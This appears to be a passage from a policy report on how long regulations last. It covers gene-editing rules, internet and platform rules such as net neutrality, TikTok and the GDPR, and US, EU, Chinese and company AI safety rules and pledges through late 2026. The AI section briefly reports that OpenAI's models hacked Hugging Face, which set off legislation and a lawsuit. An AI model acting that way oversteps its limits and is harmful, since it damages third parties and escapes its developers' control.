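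These results suggest that some researchers and companies would move if a country openly allowed embryo editing. They do not show that other governments would then loosen their rules to compete, and the response to He Jiankui was to tighten them.

### Why the two sets of rules diverged

Commercial demand fits the broad pattern, in which crop rules loosened and embryo rules held. Seed companies and farmers' organizations stood to gain from looser crop rules, and two industry associations joined the American lawsuit to defend the SECURE rule. Embryo editing has had almost no market, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have embryos tested during fertility treatment and an unaffected one implanted. But demand doesn't explain the timing well. European breeders wanted looser rules throughout the eight years it took to get them, and the American court struck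 down the SECURE rule despite industry support.

Governments largely agree on prohibiting heritable editing, but the public is less united, which weakens moral consensus as an explanation for why the restrictions have lasted. In a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, the source of O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's strictness scale, 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it and none expressly allowed it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% approved of doing so to raise intelligence. The American rider therefore blocks some uses that most voters might accept.

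Mitochondrial donation helps show whether limits on altering embryos last because of moral objections or because the benefit is small. The genetic change it makes can pass to later generations, but British legislators approved it because some families had few other ways to have a healthy, genetically related child. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. American families would benefit just as much, but the rider blocks the technique in the United States. A clear benefit can lead to an exception, but someone still has to persuade a legislature to make one.

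Scientists' own norms have influenced both sets of rules. In the 1970s geneticists voluntarily paused some experiments until the American government issued guidelines. In 2019 a group of prominent researchers called for a five-year moratorium on heritable editing, though others disagreed. Many plant scientists, meanwhile, campaigned for looser crop rules. These norms did not stop He Jiankui, but they probably left embryo editing without the expert advocates that crop editing had. Many scientists who oppose embryo editing object mainly to its current risks, so the restrictions could lose their support if the technique became safer.

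A scandal in one country can also affect attitudes in another. In July 2020 O'Brien-Udry and Pratt surveyed 1,200 Americans. Some read an invented news story, set in the United States, Britain or China, about scientists who had edited babies to remove genes linked to cancer. All the respondents then rated four statements from 0 to 10. The American version lowered support for public funding, support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments and trust in American scientists by about half a point each. Both foreign versions lowered support for funding. The Chinese version also lowered trust in American scientists and support for patients' access, while the British version's effects on these were too small to distinguish from chance.

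None of the stories raised demand for stricter regulation, perhaps because people who read no story already wanted strict rules. The experiment therefore supports only part of the idea that one country's weak rules cause a backlash elsewhere. The harm it measured was to support for funding and for treatments for patients. The survey recorded opinions just after people read the story, so the effect may fade.

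That harm gives companies that treat patients a commercial reason to oppose embryo editing. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American gene therapy trial in 1999, the whole field lost public trust and investment for years. In May 2025 three organizations representing researchers and companies in gene therapy, a much larger business, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which is a small and unprofitable use of the technology.

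Low demand, the availability of embryo testing and the interests of companies in related fields explain the contrast between crops and embryos better than moral agreement does. The embryo rules have probably not yet faced a serious test, because hardly anyone with money or votes had tried to change them before 2025. A ban on an AI use that few customers want, and that could discredit the rest of the industry, might last as the embryo rules have, but limits on the most profitable models would face pressure much sooner.

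## Internet and platform rules: repeal, court defeat and non-enforcement

Governments have repealed some internet rules and declined to enforce others, and courts have struck some down. The table below measures each rule's lifespan from the date its main duties took effect, up to December 2026 if it is still in force.

| Rule | In force | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, first version | 2011–2014 | 2 | Court annulled most of it |
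| US net neutrality, second version | 2015–2018 | 3 | Agency repealed it |
| US net neutrality, third version | Never | 0 | Court paused it, then annulled it |
| EU Data Retention Directive | 2006–2014 | 8 | Court annulled it |
| Safe Harbor data deal | 2000–2015 | 15 | Court annulled it |
| Privacy Shield data deal | 2016–2020 | 4 | Court annulled it |
| EU–US Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | 3 | Survived its first court challenge |
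| US law on TikTok | January 2025 | 12 hours in full | President declined to enforce it; a partial sale followed |
| Canada's digital services tax | 2024–2025 | 1 | Government dropped it under US pressure |
| India's tax on online advertising | 2016–2025 | 9 | Parliament repealed it during US trade talks |
| US limits on encryption exports | Cold War to 2000 | Decades | Government relaxed them |
| China's platform crackdown | 2020–2022 | 2 | Leadership eased it |
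| Britain's Online Safety Act | Since 2025 | Nearly 2 | In force |
| Australia's minimum age for social media | Since December 2025 | 1 | In force; High Court challenge |
| Section 230 (US) | Since 1996 | 30 | In force, narrowed in 2018 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Since 2018 | 8 | In force; amendments under negotiation |

These are famous cases that illustrate different routes of reversal, so the share of them that ended does not show how often internet rules end. American laws on children's online privacy (1998), electronic signatures (2000) and junk email (2003) are still in force, and a table of such rules would look much more stable. Most of the cases also come from places with strong courts, which makes annulment look more common than it probably is worldwide.

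### New rules under an old statute

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block lawful websites or favor some over others. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has tried three times to impose it under the Communications Act of 1934. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the agency's power depends on how it classifies broadband. Providers of a "telecommunications service" have heavy duties, as telephone companies do, while providers of an "information service" have few.

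The FCC's 2010 rules banned blocking but left broadband classified as an information service, the more lightly regulated category. In January 2014 an appeals court struck down most of the rules because the agency could not impose such duties on an information service. In 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority moved broadband into the more heavily regulated category and issued new rules. A Republican majority reversed both steps in late 2017, and a Democratic majority restored them in April 2024. The president's party normally gains a majority on the commission, so the policy changed after the presidency changed parties.

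The courts had allowed the changes of 2015 and 2017 under a doctrine called *Chevron*, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. An appeals court then paused the new rules before they took effect. In January 2025 it ruled that broadband is an information service, writing that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations."

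The ruling makes the absence of federal rules more durable than any of the rules were. A future Democratic majority cannot reclassify broadband again unless Congress changes the statute or the Supreme Court disagrees with the ruling. Four groups that support net neutrality decided in August 2025 not to appeal. One of their lawyers said they expected to raise the question in a later case because two other appeals courts had ruled differently, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025).

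State rules filled part of the gap. Appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state laws in an area it has no power to regulate, so its defeat in court protected the net neutrality laws of California and other states. In November 2026 California accepted federal broadband money but refused to give up its law, although the program's terms forbid such laws. The sum was $1.4 billion according to Johnson (2026), *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, and $1.8 billion according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

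An agency that regulated AI under a statute written before modern AI would face the same danger. *Loper Bright* has probably made such rules shorter-lived, since courts can now reject an agency's reading of a statute even if it is reasonable. A statute that names AI and gives an agency clear powers over it would avoid most of this risk.

### Annulment by the EU's highest court

After the terrorist bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive. It required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said.

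In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive with effect from the date it came into force. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but they objected that the directive covered people with no link to any crime and set no adequate limits on who could see the data. The case shows that a court can annul a rule under law that became binding only after the rule was adopted. The judges relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became legally binding in December 2009, more than three years after the directive.

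The annulment ended the EU's requirement to store data, but the practice took much longer to end because several governments still wanted the records. Britain's Parliament passed an emergency law within about three months to keep its own system going, and the Court ruled against general retention again in 2016, in cases from Sweden and Britain.

The same court has annulled two deals on sending personal data to the United States. EU law generally allows such transfers only if the data will be adequately protected at its destination. Under the first deal, Safe Harbor (2000), American companies certified that they followed a list of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers, and in October 2015 the court annulled the Commission decision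 behind the deal.

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, nine months later. Schrems's case returned to the Court, which annulled it too in July 2020. The judges found that American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it.

The third deal, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, depends on an executive order in which President Biden limited surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. A lower EU court dismissed a challenge by the French legislator Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and Latombe appealed. The judges assessed the deal as it stood in 2023, before President Trump, in January 2025, removed the Democratic members of a board that oversees American surveillance. The EU's approval of the deal is a formal legal act, but Trump could remove its basis by revoking Biden's order.

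Thousands of companies relied on these deals, which helps explain why governments replaced them each time. Between deals, most transfers continued under standard contracts, with more paperwork and legal risk. The overall arrangement has lasted 26 years, much longer than any single version. An international AI agreement could survive a court defeat in the same way if enough companies depended on it.

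### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business by January 19, 2025 or lose access to the market. The House passed the law by 360 votes to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18. According to *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025), Congress designed the law to need little enforcement. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok faced penalties of $5,000 per American user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty would be about $850 billion.

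The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. On January 19, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, hosting companies cut off service, and the app went offline. About 12 hours later the hosting companies restored service, apparently because Trump's team had assured them that he would protect them. Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

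The statute allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump did not certify this and renewed the pause in enforcement several times. Apple and Google restored TikTok in February, after the attorney general wrote to them. In some of the letters to companies, the government gave up its claims "irrevocably" and argued that the law could not limit the president's core powers over foreign affairs. Rozenshtein argued in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce, and that a later administration could probably disregard the promises.

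Courts could do little, because private parties in the United States generally cannot sue to make the government prosecute someone else. Farmers' groups could sue to overturn the looser rule on edited crops because the agency had issued it formally, but here the administration had changed no rule and had only declined to act. The huge penalty deterred the hosting companies for only about 12 hours and the app stores for less than four weeks, because each came to believe that nobody would collect it.

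A sale closed in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American company, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%. Apart from the change in ownership, the arrangement largely resembled one that ByteDance offered in 2023 and American politicians rejected. Supporters of the law can say it forced the sale, since ByteDance would hardly have given up control otherwise. But the sale came a year late, and the president had more say over its terms than Congress intended.

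In August 2026 the White House also ended a ban on TikTok on federal devices, saying that American ownership had removed the security threat, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Mike Masnick had objected on Techdirt's *tiktok ban* page that the statute behind the ban was still in force and its plain wording still covered the app.

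### Pressure from other countries

A digital services tax takes a share of the revenue that large internet companies earn in a country. Most of these companies are American, and US administrations of both parties have opposed such taxes. Canada's 3% tax became law in June 2024. On June 27, 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of it. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced it would drop the tax. The talks resumed, but Trump broke them off again in October over a television advertisement.

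India had taxed online advertising at 6% since 2016 and added a 2% tax on foreign online sellers in 2020. It ended the 2% tax in August 2024 and the 6% tax in April 2025, while negotiating with Washington over trade. Britain kept its own 2% tax when it signed a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, a far larger share than Britain did, so it had more to lose. The Canadian tax also had few defenders, because no group of voters had yet received anything from it.

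Pressure from foreign competitors works more slowly, as it did on American controls on encryption exports. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the United States classified strong encryption as a munition because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In the 1990s companies generally needed a license to export encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits.

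A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. American companies were selling products abroad that a student could break, while foreign rivals did not face the 40-bit limit. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

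Software companies argued that US export controls on encryption cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. Police and intelligence agencies defended the controls, while many members of Congress supported bills to loosen them. Programmers also sued, arguing that publishing computer code was speech. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

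The 1990s limits on encryption exports left websites vulnerable long after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that many sites still accepted the weakened encryption designed for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. A safety rule that changes how engineers build products can have side effects that outlast its benefits.

Encryption was especially hard to control because anyone who understood the mathematics well and had a computer could write it. Downloadable AI models raise the same problem, but advanced AI chips come from a few very expensive factories, so controls on chips should weaken more slowly.

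### China's platform crackdown

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant is a payments company linked to the online retailer Alibaba. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, had just criticized the country's financial regulation in public. The following April the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In July 2021 regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, and in September they limited children to three hours of online games a week.

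The leadership began to ease the campaign in 2022, when strict pandemic controls and a property slump were hurting the economy. That April the party's Politburo promised to support the platform companies. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023, and that July regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, which largely ended the campaign. When regulators proposed limits on spending in video games in December 2023, shares in Tencent, the largest game company, fell about 12% in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the next month.

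Most of the laws from those years remain, including statutes on data security and personal information and the limit on children's gaming. The leadership reversed the 2021 tightening by changing how it handled fines, approvals and investigations, which required no vote, so a count of repeals would miss the reversal.

Tsebelis's theory predicts that policy can change this quickly when a single veto player controls it, but it does not explain why the same leadership kept its ban on cryptocurrency. The leadership probably treated the two differently because it wanted the jobs and investment from platform companies back when growth slowed, while cryptocurrency still threatens its control over money leaving the country. An AI commitment by China would therefore probably last only while the leadership saw the danger as its own problem.

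### Tightening in Britain and Australia

In the 1990s most democracies let the internet grow with few special rules. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton administration advised governments to let the private sector lead. Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, regrets the loss of that approach and thinks no leader would propose it today. The framework was only guidance, so later governments could abandon it without repealing anything.

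Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and material harmful to children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A Conservative government first set out the plan in 2019 and passed the act in October 2023. The Labour government elected in 2024 put the act's main duties into effect in March and July 2025.

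After age checks began that summer, more than 500,000 people signed a petition for repeal, and the Reform UK party promised to repeal the act. The government refused to do so. The act has survived one change of government, but both parties supported its aims. A government led by Reform UK would be a better test of whether the act can last, and a British government with a united majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute quickly.

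Australia passed its social media ban for children under 16 in November 2024, and it took effect on December 10, 2025. Ten platforms must take reasonable steps to remove these children's accounts or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$34.5 million), according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

The effects so far are small. Australia's online safety regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before and after the law took effect. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but 81.5% had still used such a platform in the previous four weeks. Part of the gap between the last two figures is due to children watching platforms that don't require an account. A study published in June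 2026 found that 85% of a group of adolescents still used restricted platforms. ABC News gives their ages as 12 to 17, but *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 12 to 15. If the group included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law doesn't cover, the 85% figure overstates evasion.

Australia's government responded to widespread evasion of its social media ban for under-16s by promising to strengthen the law (Kaye, 2026, *Australia vows to bullet-proof ban on social media for under-16s*). Algeria also did not loosen its cryptocurrency ban despite widespread evasion.

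The more immediate threat to the law is in court. In November 2026 Australia's High Court heard challenges from Reddit and a rights group, who argue that the law violates the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. The government called the law a modest step to reduce harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026).

The law's opponents are in a weak position outside the courts because the children it restricts cannot vote, and it stops applying to each of them at 16. Noah Jones, one of two 15-year-olds who originally joined the rights group's case, was no longer subject to the law by the time of the hearing. A rule may last even if it achieves little when its opponents keep leaving the affected group.

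### Why Section 230 has lasted

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects them when they remove material in good faith. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the parts of the act that restricted indecent material online, but Section 230 remained in force. The main amendment, in 2018, removed protection against some claims about sex trafficking.

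Both Trump and Biden have called for the repeal of Section 230. Trump's 2020 executive order to narrow its protection lasted less than a year before Biden revoked it. Congress has not repealed the section, largely because many Republicans complain that platforms remove too much content, while many Democrats complain that they remove too little. Few replacements would satisfy both sides, so the winset, Tsebelis's term for the set of policies that could replace the status quo, is nearly empty.

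The section also has many beneficiaries. Large platforms could afford to defend themselves without it, but small forums and review sites might have to close their comment sections. These businesses assumed from the start that they would not be liable for their users' posts, so repeal would harm them immediately. This is close to the path dependence Pierson described.

Copying by other countries matters less here because few adopted protection this broad. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada does include a similar clause, and American negotiators may have hoped it would discourage Congress from repealing the section. But Congress can change a domestic statute even if doing so breaches a trade agreement.

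### The GDPR under pressure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data and gives people the right to see, correct and delete information about themselves. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Several things protect the GDPR from repeal. Every EU member state has a data protection authority whose work depends on the regulation. Companies that have already hired specialists and redesigned their systems have less to gain from repeal than they did in 2018. Brazil, Kenya and other countries have passed similar laws, partly because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a fundamental right, so courts would continue to enforce some protection even without the regulation.

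The first serious attempt to loosen the GDPR began in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also covered the EU's AI Act. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission expects the package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Its most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. If someone could use information to identify an individual, that information would no longer automatically count as personal data for every organization that held it. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition would have weakened all of it.

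National governments opposed this change from February 2026. On October 21 the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EU's data protection authorities had also objected to the change in a joint opinion. But the Council accepted other parts of the package, and its text would allow some use of sensitive data, with safeguards, to train AI models, clarify the legal basis for training on personal data, and require fewer cookie consent notices. In late October, Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before negotiations on a final text can begin.

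Both sides are dissatisfied. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council wants to make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of privacy. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a trade union research institute concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' rights over their data. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their data to defend their employment rights. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplifying GDPR rules.

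The dispute gives some indication of what protects a rule from being loosened. Business groups asked for looser rules even though companies had already spent money on compliance, perhaps because compliance also has yearly costs. The definition has survived so far mainly because of the data protection authorities and national governments. If the rest of the package passes, the GDPR will remain in force but restrict AI developers less than before.

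## AI safety rules and pledges since 2023

In 2023, after ChatGPT made AI famous, governments began writing rules specifically for the most advanced models, known as frontier models. In the three years since, a US president has revoked his predecessor's AI order, the EU has postponed part of its main AI law, and companies have rewritten their own safety pledges. Some governments have also tightened their rules, including a US administration that took office promising to loosen them.

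### American federal policy

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required anyone training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute. It also covered privacy, discrimination and jobs, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after it was signed. In Thrower's data, the average executive order had only an 11% chance of being revoked over the whole of the next presidential term.

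The Commerce Department had proposed an agency rule on the same reports but never finished it, so Trump could end the reporting requirement by signing an order. The AI Safety Institute, a government office that tests models by agreement with their developers, survived. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given the task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

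Policy began to shift again in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic released a model called Mythos to only a few partners because it was so good at hacking. Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing such models on May 21, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says he reportedly rejected it after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a revised version on June 2.

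The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order gave it 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets those 30 days before a model's release to other "trusted partners", which may come earlier than the public release cited in news reports of a month of testing. The order requires nothing of developers and rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement, so it revived federal testing without restoring Biden's reporting requirement for developers. Even so, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, thought the draft and the signed order were substantially the same and noted that companies still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

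Ten days later the administration imposed a much stricter rule. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an export control directive on June 12 barred everyone except US nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. On June 26 the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on June 30 the commerce secretary lifted the directive by letter, after 18 days. The EU, which had just negotiated access to Mythos, lost it within days of the offer. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly because the government asked it to.

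The directive and the request restricted models far more than the executive order did, although the government didn't need a vote or a public comment period to issue either one, and could drop them just as easily. In the same month, another directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, so a company could lose government business by keeping its own limits.

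In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress soon introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A second, bipartisan bill proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) quoted the president's answer that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.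 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) pointed out that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, though its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

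*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the creation of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and that one of the leaders is building a reporting system. The leaders commissioned a study of AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules.

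In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later he warned foreign leaders against robust regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that his government had just moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in other countries. The two remarks are compatible if he means voluntary steps at home and export controls abroad, which is roughly the policy he has followed since June.

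### Summit declarations

At the first in a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed. The declaration created no legal duties. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the company commitments discussed below.

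At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. Britain objected instead that the statement was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

All three governments endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and an American official at the summit said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration included little on safety, so the rise in signatures between Paris and New Delhi is weak evidence that international cooperation on safety recovered.

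The G7 group of rich democracies also changed course. In 2023 it published a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Kraus found that its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". The 2023 code still exists, so the G7 lost interest rather than repealing it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its earlier pledge to study bias. A pledge by AI companies to protect elections, signed at the Munich Security Conference in 2024, expired at the end of that year without a replacement.

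Kraus also lists work that continued, including joint tests by several countries' institutes and a UN scientific panel. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said days later that he had not wanted to do anything, because the United States was ahead.

### What companies did with the Seoul commitments

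Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

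The promise to publish has the best record. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories, including the leading American developers, had published a framework. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

Companies have been less consistent in keeping their promise to be open about their tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

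Of the AI safety pledges, the promise to stop development when safeguards are inadequate has weakened most. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. It argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer. Both changes fit the theory that competitive pressure weakens commitments, and Anthropic's is stronger evidence because the company had made the promise central to its reputation.

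Neither company had to renounce the Seoul text, because each signatory sets its own thresholds and writes its own framework. It can loosen both and still say it complies. The commitments have therefore lasted better as a requirement to publish frameworks than as a limit on dangerous models. Rugaber and colleagues report, however, that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord.

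### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

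Governments argued over the duties on general-purpose models before the act passed. France first proposed regulating these models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. In between, French founders had started the AI company Mistral, and one of them, a former French minister, warned that the act could kill it. The duties stayed in the final text. Kraus argues that Trump's election cannot explain the whole shift away from safety, since France's reversal came a year earlier.

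The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them and entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most uses, a delay of 16 months, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

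The same regulation tightened other parts of the act. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the act has since December 2, 2026 banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. xAI's chatbot Grok had produced many sexualized images of real people around the start of that year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. ComplexDiscovery reported that the office's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, as planned. The Commission can now fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

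The EU may have delayed the duties on high-risk AI systems, but kept those on general-purpose models on schedule, because the high-risk duties affect more companies. They apply to banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe, while the strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to a few developers, most of them American. This fits Pierson's point that laws covering many industries unite their opponents. It is too early to call the delay a reversal because the new dates are fixed, but a second postponement in 2027 would make it look like one.

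### State laws and attempts to override them

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters and exposed them to lawsuits. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

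SB 53 turned part of the Seoul commitments into a legal duty. The law requires disclosure and leaves the content of the safeguards largely to the company. A company may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The legislature had passed a stricter version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

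Opponents in Washington have tried several ways to stop state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado had already postponed that law once.

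Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later compromise by a Republican and a Democrat that would suspend some state laws for three years and create a federal framework. Congress was still deadlocked by the end of September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

The state laws have so far survived because their opponents needed Congress to override them, while a president could revoke Biden's order with one signature. Plaintiffs have also begun to use the state laws in court. Duball reports that those in a class action over the Hugging Face hack cite California's act to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its models acted on their own.

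### China's course

China has mostly added rules since 2023 and has not changed course as sharply as the United States. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, followed by a requirement to label AI-generated content in September 2025 and an AI provision in its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026. In December 2025, regulators proposed controls on chatbots that imitate human companions.

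A general AI law has made less progress. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 listed one, but the 2025 plan did not. The leadership seems to prefer narrow rules that a ministry can revise quickly, which also leaves it freer to support Chinese developers.

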